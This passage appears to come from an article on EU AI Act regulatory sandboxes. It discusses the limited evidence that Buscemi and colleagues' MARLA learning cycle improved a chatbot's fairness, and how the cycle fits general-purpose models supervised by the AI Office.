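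It isn't evidence that the Act, or the MARLA cycle, made the chatbot fairer. Buscemi and colleagues say they would need a controlled comparison to show that the cycle led to an improvement, and they didn't attempt one. They also cite a review of ten years of financial sandboxes that found limited evidence that the sandboxes benefited the wider regulatory system. To make learning more likely, they recommend setting objectives in advance, keeping negative results and reporting evidence in comparable forms. A staggered study would need to do the same.

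There is little to learn from yet because the July 2026 amendments postponed the main high-risk duties and gave member states until August 2027 to set up their sandboxes. The cycle also suits frontier models poorly. National authorities are supposed to collect experience from many companies and pass it up to the European level, but the AI Office supervises general-purpose models directly. Buscemi and colleagues leave open whether the cycle can work as well without national authorities as intermediaries.
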